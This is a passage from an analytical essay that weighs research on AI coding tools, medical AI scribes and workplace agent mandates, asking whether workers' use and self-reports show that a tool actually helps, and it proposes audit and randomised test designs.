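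Even people who had tried the assistant before they had to use it made fewer repeated and off-task queries when the quota fell. A quota can therefore distort the records of willing users as well as reluctant ones, so an employer can't correct for this just by looking at people who were keen from the start.

### How much evidence a quota destroys

An invented example shows how much less an employer can learn from use under a quota. Suppose half of all agents serve their users badly. When staff are free to choose, use lasts a year in 40% of the deployments with a bad agent and 70% of those with a good one. With a quota, it lasts in 85% and 90%. These figures give the following likelihood ratios and probabilities:

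| | Likelihood ratio for lasting use | Chance the agent is bad if use lasts | Chance the agent is bad if use collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 40/70 = 0.57 | 36% | 67% |
| Quota | 85/90 = 0.94 | 49% | 60% |

When workers are free to choose, lasting use lowers the probability of a bad agent from 50% to 40/(40 + 70), or 36%. Under the quota, lasting use lowers it only to 85/(85 + 90), or 49%, so the employer learns almost nothing from that use.

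Of 200 deployments, half of them with bad agents, 110 last when workers choose freely and 175 last under the quota. But 45 of the additional 65 have bad agents. An employer who counted lasting deployments as successes would think the quota had worked very well.

When use collapses despite a quota, that is still a warning, because workers have risked a penalty to avoid the agent. In this example, it raises the probability that the agent is bad to 60%. But use collapses in only 25 of the 200 deployments under the quota, compared with 90 when workers are free to choose, so the employer would rarely get the warning.

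### Pretending to use AI, and hiding it

Some workers go along with an AI programme in meetings and then avoid the tools. Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School call this "symbolic adoption", and think it happens when a tool threatens people's sense of being good at their jobs. In *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* (Dunham, 2026), Narayandas sums up the attitude as "I will smile, but I will not adopt." He compares it to the early days of sales software, when salespeople refused to enter their data because it might expose how they really won deals.

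Other workers use AI mainly for show. Cawley (2026) reports in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* that most developers fear losing their jobs if they don't use AI. Hale (2026) describes in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* employees who feel they must use AI even when it slows them down, and who lie about how much it has helped. Asking staff whether they benefit from an agent therefore won't necessarily correct a misleading usage log, since the same fear can distort their answers too.

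*The Performative Adoption Diagnostic* (Sneider, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,000 people by the consulting firm BCG, in which anxious workers used AI for 65% of their tasks, compared with 42% for workers with little anxiety. Yet the anxious workers scored 4.6 out of 5 on measures of resistance to AI, so heavy use was a poor sign of enthusiasm. Sneider concludes that fear drives people to comply, but people whose jobs AI can largely do might both use it more and worry more, without the worry causing the use.

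Workers can also have reasons to hide their AI use. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and others in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24% when the employee had. The supervisors knew about the AI use but were not judging the quality of the work, so an employee with an excellent report could still lose their trust. Cawley (2026), in *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses*, links younger workers' concealment to their efforts to keep their jobs.

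A worker could easily feel both pressures at once. A consultant might send the official agent pointless requests to raise her usage figures on the dashboard, then write the actual report with a personal chatbot and present it as unaided work. The employer's records would show heavy use of the official agent, which doesn't help her, and no use of the chatbot, which does.

### One tool in two divisions of a law firm

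Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University, Roshni Raveendhran and Tami Kim interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company to study how employers introduce AI tools. According to Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?*, people whose employers required them to use AI felt this had stripped their work of meaning, and they became less motivated to learn new skills.

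The researchers also spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm that were similar in size, practice area and pay. Both had the same AI tool for drafting contracts. In one, the manager presented it to paralegals as a way to produce documents faster. In the other, the manager asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they would do with more time. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more and experimented with it 70% more.

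Besides hearing a different pitch from its manager, the second division had formal training, weekly lunches for sharing tips and time set aside to try things out. With only two divisions, the study can't show which of these differences mattered or rule out others between the teams. But it does show that use of the same tool can vary a great deal with how managers introduce it, even when nobody sets a quota.

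Use also depended on how the firm assessed people. Canadian HR Reporter's *Want staff to embrace AI at work?* (2026) says that use rose at first when other divisions copied the second manager's message, but later fell where the firm still judged paralegals mainly by how many cases they got through. A vendor looking at the logs could have mistaken the decline for people growing tired of the tool. Karunakaran also warns against rewarding token counts, because workers who chased them sometimes didn't check their work and left errors in legal briefs.

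Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article reporting that researchers found compulsory use may raise productivity in the short term, but that over time employees tend to feel devalued and look for ways to comply only nominally. If that pattern is common, an employer who evaluates a mandate after a few weeks will probably judge it too favorably.

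### The case for a compulsory trial

The best argument for a mandate is that workers may reject a good tool before they have learned to use it. Gil Luria, an analyst who called Amazon's token race unhealthy, told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. The medical-device company's experience fits this. More than 85% of its staff ignored the assistant in the first month, though the company gave the example of a salesperson using it to prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of the 40 to 60 it took by hand.

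Suppose, with invented figures, that learning to use the drafting agent takes a consultant six hours in the first month, and the agent then saves two hours every month. A consultant who gives up after a month will say that the agent wastes time, which is true of their experience. Over a full year, it would have saved them a net 16 hours. A three-month compulsory trial would let the consultant see two months of savings before deciding.

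Gong and colleagues' results support the first step of this argument, that a mandate can get people to try a tool. The share of staff who had ever used the assistant rose from 14.8% to 46% in the first month of the quota, although every branch introduced the quota at the same time, so there was no comparison group. It is less clear that many of them learned anything useful, since a person can submit 200 trivial queries without discovering what the assistant is good for. People who try a tool also see it fail, and in Dietvorst's experiments seeing an algorithm's mistakes put people off using it even when it performed better than they did.

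Use after the mandate ends is much better evidence than use during it. By then everyone has tried the agent, including people who would never have opened it voluntarily, and they can stop without a penalty. Suppose workers keep using the agent after a compulsory trial in 30% of deployments with a bad agent and 80% of those with a good one. Continued use would then lower the probability that the agent is bad from 50% to 27%, compared with 36% in the earlier example of free choice without a trial. This assumes the trial taught workers enough to judge the agent better, which it might not if they spent it filling a quota.

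Total use will probably fall after the mandate ends, even if the agent is good, because workers will stop using it just to meet the quota. The employer should look at whether they still use it for real work. The medical-device company can't tell yet, because it has lowered its quota but not removed it.

Workers also need to believe that the mandate is over. If they suspect that managers are still watching, as some at Amazon did, they may keep using the agent for the same reasons as before. They need a workable alternative too. If the consultancy threw out its report templates during the trial, consultants might keep using the agent only because starting from a blank page would be worse.

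## Whether workers can tell what helps them

Workers who freely use an agent may still wrongly believe that it helps them. Researchers have tested this by asking people how much time a tool saves them and comparing their answers with measured times or computer logs. Most of the good tests involve programmers using coding tools or doctors using AI scribes.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

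METR ran its first trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

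The programmers forecast the effect of AI before each task and estimated it again after the study. Outside experts made forecasts too. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
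| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the programmers' estimate lies well outside it.

This is a problem for treating free use as evidence of time saved, because AI was optional on the tasks where the researchers allowed it. As Becker and colleagues point out, a programmer who wanted to work fast and noticed that AI was slowing them down would have stopped using it. The programmers used AI in 84% of the AI-allowed tasks for which the researchers analysed screen recordings.

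The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they never saw the comparison that would have corrected them. With AI, they also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking output. One said this "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes losing some of the time AI had saved to cleaning up the same small faults in its code.

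After the trial, 69% of the programmers continued to use Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudging its speed was the only reason, and suggest that some programmers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. If so, their continued use was good evidence that they liked working with Cursor but was misleading about how fast they worked.

### What programmers say about newer tools

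The 19% slowdown is out of date, because coding agents have improved greatly since early 2025. METR found in its later trial that they probably speed programmers up, though tasks missing from the trial made it unclear by how much. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 changes made between April 2025 and June 2026 to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's work would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. These estimates are rough because AI models, three in all, made them.

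People do not necessarily get better at judging tools as the tools improve. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median answer was lower for how much more valuable AI had made their work, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

An AI agent can speed up a task without benefiting the worker, because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a consultant uses an agent to add an appendix of charts to a report in one hour instead of five. If she would never have made the appendix by hand, she has spent an extra hour on the report, and the client may not read the appendix.

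METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and is confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay, and METR considers these answers weak evidence.

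In the 2025 trial, tasks with AI took about one and a half times as long as programmers believed (119 minutes instead of 80). If people still made the same proportional error, someone who felt three times as fast would really be about twice as fast, but someone who felt 20% faster would be slower. Nobody has shown that the error is still that large. The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared programmers' beliefs with measured results for the same people on the same measure. Even so, the arithmetic suggests that people are less likely to be wrong about whether a tool helps when it helps a great deal.

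Programmers may also be better at judging which tasks AI suits than at judging how much time it saves. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed data from the later trial. On tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, it saved an estimated 12% of their time, compared with 6% across all tasks. METR's own estimates from these data could not rule out zero effect, so the difference may be noise. If it is real, programmers' choices about which tasks to give an agent reflect useful knowledge, even if they overestimate how much time it saves on every task.

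### Two scribes at UCLA

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to use one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX or Nabla, or to continue as before. Those with a scribe could choose when to use it during the two-month trial. The table compares each scribe with the group that had none, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

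| | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which physicians used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Time spent writing each note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

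An employer who chose the more heavily used scribe would have bought DAX, which produced no significant change in note time. The two scribes' intervals for note time overlap, so Nabla's advantage is uncertain. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares them directly and puts Nabla 7.8% ahead, with an interval that barely excludes zero. The physicians didn't choose between the products, so the small difference in use may reflect who was in each group.

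Even Nabla's saving was small in absolute terms. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users spent 41 seconds less on the average note than before the trial, and the comparison group spent 18 seconds less, a difference of 23 seconds. That difference is averaged over all visits, including those in which physicians didn't use the scribe. If the whole saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which they did, it was about 78 seconds for each of those.

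Vanderbilt's clinicians thought their scribe saved them six minutes per visit, which is more than the four and a half minutes that UCLA's Nabla group had been spending on an entire note. The two hospitals' doctors may write very different notes, and Vanderbilt's clinicians may have counted work that UCLA's measure left out. But they may also have overestimated the time they saved, as the programmers did.

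The other scores suggest that both scribes helped. Physicians with DAX reported improvements in burnout, task load and exhaustion at least as large as those reported by physicians with Nabla, although DAX had saved them little or no time. They may value something other than saved time, such as not having to remember a conversation until they can write it up. But the physicians reported these scores themselves and knew whether they had a scribe. Lukac and colleagues treat the improvements as findings that need larger trials.

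### Asking doctors about time and checking the log

The most direct test of doctors' beliefs comes from the University of California, San Francisco. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2026) asked doctors who had chosen to adopt a scribe whether it reduced the time they spent on notes. They compared each answer with the record system's log from before and after the doctor adopted the scribe.

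As a group, the physicians seemed to be right that the scribe saved them time. Of the 252 who answered, 86.5% said it did, and in the wider group of 310 adopters, average documentation time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per hour of scheduled appointments. But the researchers found no significant association between what each physician reported and how much that physician's logged time had changed.

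Physicians whose logged time had not changed had a 31.1% chance of saying that the scribe had "significantly" reduced it. For those who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, a very large saving, the chance was 42.5%, or about 1.4 times as high. Suppose half of a group of physicians had saved that much time and the other half had saved none. If one of them reported a significant reduction, the probability that this physician had saved time would rise only from 50% to 58%.

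Documentation time varies from week to week for many reasons, which makes any real association harder to detect. The physicians may also have been describing a drop in mental effort, which Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest could feel like time saved.

How often physicians used the scribe was a better guide. Documentation time was half a minute lower per scheduled hour for every additional 10% of visits in which they used it. Physicians who had been slow at documentation gained the most. But physicians chose which visits to use the scribe for, so they may have used it more in weeks when the notes were easy anyway.

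### Heavier users and larger savings

A much larger study supports the link between use and time saved. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. They examined how each group's working time changed, which removes fixed differences between clinicians. The first two rows show minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time:

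| Change compared with clinicians who had no scribe | All with a scribe | Used it in under half of visits, or use unknown | Used it in half of visits or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time in the record system | −13.4 | −9.1 | −21.3 |
| Time on documentation | −16.0 | −9.8 | −27.3 |
| Visits per week | +0.5 | +0.2 (not significant) | +1.0 |

This is some of the best evidence that how often workers use a tool can reflect how much it helps them, at least when they choose how much to use it. The reason may be that clinicians use the scribe more when it suits their work, or that they need to use it regularly before it saves much time. Only 32% of those with access used it in at least half their visits. An employer who pushed the rest to do so would get the larger saving only under the second explanation.

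Rotenstein and colleagues' study was observational, so something else could have changed for the heavy users when they received the scribe. They also found no significant change in work outside normal hours, and they did not measure burnout.

### Feeling less exhausted

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial in Wisconsin that did measure it. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all 66 clinicians started using an AI scribe in one of three waves over 24 weeks. Chance decided who started when, and the clinicians still waiting served as a comparison group.

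Their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. They also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. Work outside normal hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

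Ten participants interviewed after the trial talked about time, but also about paying more attention to patients and feeling less mental strain. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital removed the scribe. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-site study, says the time savings are too modest to fully explain the drops in burnout that others have found.

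The exhaustion score rests on self-report, but this is less of a weakness than it would be for time. Doctors are best placed to know whether they feel exhausted, and they didn't have to judge whether the scribe was the cause, because the trial tested that by randomising the order. They may still have exaggerated, since the trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the tool, and they knew when they had it. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, acknowledge that people in their own study may have answered favourably to please their managers, because the survey was not anonymous. The wider evidence on mental effort is also thin. In the 2026 review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, the pooled reduction in mental demand comes from only two studies,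 and its interval includes no effect.

Hospitals may still accept satisfaction and use as evidence that a tool helps workers. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, report 96.6% satisfaction at the Cleveland Clinic, where people who had used an AI scribe at least 50 times used it in 70% of eligible visits. The 70% figure leaves out people who tried the scribe and soon gave up. Employees of the scribe's vendor co-wrote the paper, which mentions documentation time as a measure the clinic and vendor would monitor but gives no result for it.

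### Work that lands on a colleague

A worker can judge accurately how a tool affects their own time and still miss how it burdens other people. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp gave the name "workslop" to AI-made work that looks good but does little to advance the task. They surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the US, and 40% said they had received some in the past month, according to Fortune (2025).

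Estimates of what workslop costs may overstate the part due to AI. A BetterUp researcher told AB magazine, a publication for accountants, that employees report spending nearly two hours on each piece of workslop. But the same employees thought it took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI, so they would have spent most of the two hours on the task anyway. The Decoder reports that the researchers put the cost at $186 a month per employee. If that figure counts the full two hours, the part due to AI is closer to $31.

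All of this rests on self-report, and recipients often have to guess whether AI was involved. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 61% of whom had avoided revealing their use of AI. Recipients may therefore blame AI for a colleague's own bad writing and fail to notice when good work was made with AI. The surveys suggest that workslop is common, but they don't reliably measure how much harm it does.

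The sender has little chance of noticing the problem. Suppose a consultant saves 45 minutes by sending four colleagues an unedited summary from the agent, and each of them spends an extra 20 minutes working out what it means. The consultant is right that the agent saved her time, but the team has lost 35 minutes overall. She will probably do it again unless someone complains. In the BetterUp survey, about half of recipients thought less of the sender's creativity, ability or reliability, but people tend not to tell a colleague that.

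Medical notes can create the same problem, because other doctors rely on them later. The UCLA physicians reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. A doctor can easily miss an omission in a fluent draft, and the next doctor has no recording to check the note against. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) reports that humans still write better notes than AI scribes.

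### Later corrections and lost practice

Some problems caused by using a tool affect the person who used it, but only weeks or years later. In software, companies can see some of these problems because their systems record code reviews, bugs and failures. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

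These figures come from company systems, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. Developers who write more code will produce more bugs, but that alone wouldn't raise the number of incidents per change. The data still can't prove that AI caused the increase, since companies that adopted it may have changed other things at the same time.

Workers notice some corrections, particularly those they make themselves. In research by the software company Workday, which Larridin cites, employees said that fixing, rewriting or clarifying poor output took up 37% of the time AI saved them. If that is accurate, an agent that seems to save ten hours saves a little over six. But employees estimated both the time saved and the time spent on corrections, and their estimates can't include problems nobody has discovered.

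Loss of skill is probably the hardest harm for a worker to notice, because it can make the agent appear more useful. Suppose a consultant takes ten hours to write a report alone and eight with the agent. After a year of relying on it, she would need twelve hours alone and still takes eight with it. The agent now saves her four hours instead of two, although it hasn't improved and she has become slower without it. Comparing the two, she will correctly conclude that she needs the agent more than before. Becker and colleagues raise the possibility that programmers with long experience of AI may show larger measured gains partly because they have become worse at working without it, but they had no data to test this.

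The scribe studies were too short to settle the question. UCLA's trial lasted two months, and the estimates from the five health systems are most reliable for the first five months. Rotenstein and colleagues found the largest time savings among residents, doctors still in training, who spent 94 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time. That figure is uncertain because only 37 residents had a scribe. Writing notes is also part of how doctors learn to reason about a case, and the researchers say the effect on residents' learning is unknown. An editorial quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* calls for studies of trainees' reasoning and skills, and complains that research so far has concentrated on the outcomes "easiest to count".

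A resident who saves an hour and a half a day has a good reason to keep using the scribe. If it does slow their learning, they may not find out until they have to work without it, and even then they won't know how good they would otherwise have become.

### What workers are in a position to know

Workers seem to judge a benefit well when they can feel it directly. They know whether work has become less tiring or tedious, and the Wisconsin trial suggests such improvements can be real even when the time saved is small. They can also recognise failures that appear quickly, such as code that crashes. They probably have some idea of which tasks a tool suits, though the evidence for that is weaker.

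Workers are much worse at judging how much time a tool saves, because they have to compare their work with work they didn't do. They are less likely to mistake a large saving for a loss, but the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether the tool saved them time. Asking more people doesn't solve this if they all make the same mistake. Workers also have little information about problems that affect colleagues or appear much later, and they may mistake flattery for a fair opinion of their work.

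If the consultancy bought the agent to make report-writing less of a strain, and consultants keep using it when they could easily stop, the agent has therefore probably done so. Their continued use is much weaker evidence that it helps them write reports faster or more accurately, and their own estimates of the time saved may not add much.

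## Tests that separate the explanations

Suppose half the consultants use the drafting agent every week, a quarter have given it up and the rest have never opened it. All four views can explain those figures. The users may have found a good tool or may be wrong about a bad one, and the others may have run into real faults or may just prefer their old habits. Five kinds of test should give different results depending on which explanation is right:

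| Test | If free use is good evidence | If avoidance exposes a poor fit | If avoidance comes from the workers | If high use hides poor service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice between the agent and a workable alternative | People choose whichever gives better results | People decline the agent on tasks it does badly | People decline it even on tasks it does better | People choose it even on tasks it does worse |
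| Blind audit of outputs | Accepted outputs are mostly sound | Overridden outputs are wrong far more often than accepted ones | Overridden outputs are wrong about as often as accepted ones | Many accepted outputs are wrong |
| Random access or encouragement | People who take up the agent get better results and keep using it | People who take it up gain nothing and soon stop | People gain who would otherwise have avoided it | Use and satisfaction rise, but results do not |
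| Temporary withdrawal | Results get worse and people ask for the agent back | Results hold up and few people ask for it back | Users' results fall to the level of colleagues who avoided it | Results hold up, but many people ask for it back |
| Observation and interviews of people who quit or never started | They have little work that suits the agent | They can point to specific faults | They mention habits or fears, or faults that nobody can reproduce | They describe problems that satisfied users have missed |

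Because the answer may differ between tasks, the consultancy should analyse each kind of work separately.

### Letting people choose

For the first test, the consultancy would keep its report templates, let consultants choose whether to use the agent for each report, and compare the hours spent and the errors clients found. The main danger is confounding, where the two sets of reports differ in some other way that affects the results. Suppose simple reports take two hours and complex ones six, with or without the agent, and consultants write equal numbers of each. If they use the agent for 80% of the simple reports and 20% of the complex ones, reports will average 2.8 hours with the agent and 5.2 without it, so the agent will seem to save almost half the time although it saves none.

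Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, faced this problem at Stanford, where 100 emergency physicians decided patient by patient whether to use an AI scribe. They used it in 18.2% of 10,344 visits, more often for younger and less seriously ill patients. During their shifts, physicians spent an average of 173 seconds on each note with the scribe and 254 without it. Adjusting for differences such as age and severity reduced the gap only from 81 seconds to 73.

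Physicians might still have recognised easy visits by signs that the records don't contain, so the researchers also looked at work that the scribe could not speed up, such as ordering tests. If the visits with a scribe had just been easier, this work should have taken less time too, but it mostly did not. That is fairly good evidence that the scribe saved time.

A further check is less convincing because it makes chance, but not confounding, an unlikely explanation for the apparent saving. The researchers randomly shuffled the labels showing which of each physician's visits had used the scribe, and the saving fell to about zero, which they took as evidence against confounding. But shuffling also breaks any link between the scribe and easy visits, so the saving would have disappeared even if easy visits had explained all of it.

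The researchers also calculate that the scribe would save 24 minutes a shift if a physician used it for all 20 patients. At the rate physicians actually used it, the saving would be about four and a half minutes. The larger figure assumes the scribe would help just as much in visits where physicians chose not to use it.

To test whether consultants choose to use an agent when it helps them, an employer can ask them before each report whether they want it, then decide at random whether they get it. If the agent saves time only on the reports they wanted it for, they chose well. If it saves as much time on the other reports, they were avoiding a tool that could help them.

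### Auditing accepted and overridden outputs

An audit shows whether people override the right outputs. The consultancy would take random samples of the drafts that consultants accepted and of those they overrode, hide which were which, and ask experienced colleagues to look for serious errors. Auditors who knew that a colleague had overridden a draft would probably search harder for faults in it.

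In this invented example, staff at two firms each override 200 of an agent's 1,000 outputs:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden outputs that are wrong | 60% (120 of 200) | 12% (24 of 200) |
| Accepted outputs that are wrong | 10% (80 of 800) | 10% (80 of 800) |
| Wrong outputs that staff override | 60% (120 of 200) | 23% (24 of 104) |
| Right outputs that staff override | 10% (80 of 800) | 20% (176 of 896) |
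| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 1.2 |

At Firm A, staff tend to override the agent when it makes mistakes. At Firm B, overrides are barely related to mistakes, so most must have another cause, such as habit, distrust or a quality the auditors did not judge. Auditors can judge more of those qualities if they know what each output was for. At both firms, staff also accepted 80 wrong outputs, which is relevant to whether high use hides poor service.

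If the auditors checked 100 outputs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the gap at Firm A would run from about 39 to 61 percentage points. At Firm B it would run from about −7 to 11, so the audit could not show whether staff were better than chance at spotting mistakes.

Auditors make mistakes too. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them which were which. The reviewers approved only 68% of the human-written changes. If the consultancy's auditors also failed 32% of good outputs, and caught all the bad ones, they would report error rates of 73% and 39% at Firm A instead of 60% and 10%. An employer can estimate how often auditors reject good outputs, and correct for it, by including some outputs already known to be good.

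Medical researchers can compare people's decisions with a diagnosis that experts have made separately. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors diagnose 100 images of ears, first alone and then, three months later, with suggestions from an image classifier, a much simpler system than an agent. In 499 cases, a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the classifier's. The doctors were right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they adopted its suggestion and in 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it.

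Most of the rejections were therefore mistakes, but only because so few of the suggestions were wrong. The percentages imply that the classifier was wrong in about 4% of the suggestions the doctors adopted and at least 32% of those they rejected, which means the doctors were at least four times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one. The test images may also have favoured the classifier, because the researchers used only images on which two specialists agreed. This excluded ambiguous images, on which a doctor might have had good reason to disagree with the classifier.

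An audit can rule out some explanations even if it does not compare accepted and rejected advice. Before the trial described earlier, Penda Health reviewed 100 random cases from the first version of its tool, which gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. Korom and colleagues report that the reviewers rated 85 of the responses four or five out of five and found none unsafe. Clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Bad advice was therefore unlikely to explain the low use, and Penda rebuilt the tool to run without a click.

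### Why recorded reasons are not enough

Reading the reasons people gave for rejecting an agent's work doesn't replace an audit, because those records can't always show whether the agent was at fault. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the discussions and test results for 353 rejected pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by coding agents. They found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons to do with the project, such as someone else having already made the change, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

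The reasons for rejection matter when comparing agents. In the wider dataset, projects rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of those from OpenAI's Codex, but clear agent failures explained only 24% of Devin's rejections in the sample, compared with 48% of Codex's. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 11% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's were rejected because of a clear failure. The unexplained rejections could reverse that order, but the overall rejection rates are a poor guide to which agent made more mistakes.

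Acceptance is also ambiguous. Of 364 accepted pull requests, 15.4% had needed feedback or corrections from a reviewer. The researchers knew which pull requests projects had accepted, and they looked for reasons in the record instead of judging the code independently. A blind audit could have assessed even the third of rejections that had no visible reason.

Other samples have the same gap. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that 67.9% of 654 rejected pull requests lacked clear feedback, and that some reviewers rejected agents' work because they distrusted AI code. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), reviewers had abandoned 38% of 600 rejected pull requests, while problems in the code accounted for 22%.

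### Encouraging a random half of the staff

In an encouragement trial, an employer encourages a random selection of workers to use the agent, for example by giving them an hour's training, and leaves everyone free to use it or not. Because the selection is random, the workers who were encouraged and those who weren't should be similar and have similar work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of the comparison group use the agent and 50% of the encouraged group do. The encouraged group also works four minutes less a day on average for the same output. For every 100 people encouraged, 20 have started using the agent because of the push, and the group has saved 400 minutes:

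4 minutes / (50% − 30%) = 20 minutes a day for each person whom the encouragement moved to use the agent

This calculation needs several assumptions:

- Chance decided who got the encouragement, and the employer measured everyone's time, including that of people who ignored it.
- The encouragement saved time only by getting people to start using the agent. If the training also taught keyboard shortcuts that saved everyone two minutes, only the other two minutes came from the agent, and the answer would be 10. The same problem arises if the training helped existing users get more out of it.
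- The encouragement did not put anyone off the agent.
- One person's use did not change anyone else's working time.

The division also magnifies uncertainty. If the four-minute average has a confidence interval of one to seven minutes, the 20-minute estimate has one at least as wide as five to 35 minutes.

The result applies only to the people who used the agent because they were encouraged to. It does not show how much the agent helps the 30% who would have used it anyway, or how much it would help the 50% who still did not. But the people who were persuaded are especially informative about avoidance, because they would otherwise have avoided the agent. If they save 20 minutes and their reports are just as good, they were probably missing out on a useful tool. If they save nothing, or clients find more errors, they had good reason not to use it.

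The largest published trial of this kind gave people access instead of encouragement. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms and let them decide whether to use it. Microsoft employs most of the researchers. Workers given a licence, including those who didn't use it, averaged 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without one. The researchers used the same kind of division to estimate that workers who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because they had been given access saved 3.6 hours a week.

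The second estimate assumes that only regular users saved time. But more than 90% of the people with a licence used Copilot at least once, and if occasional users also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high. Counting everyone who ever used it would give an estimate close to 1.3 hours. The researchers also could not see what anyone wrote, so the trial measured only time and cannot show whether the emails were any good.

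The average person with a licence used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. Workers' employers explained 25.6% of the variation in use, while their earlier habits in Outlook, Teams and Word explained 11.8%. Because the product was much the same everywhere, low use at a particular firm may have more to do with its training or management than with the tool or the individual workers.

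### When one person's agent affects a colleague

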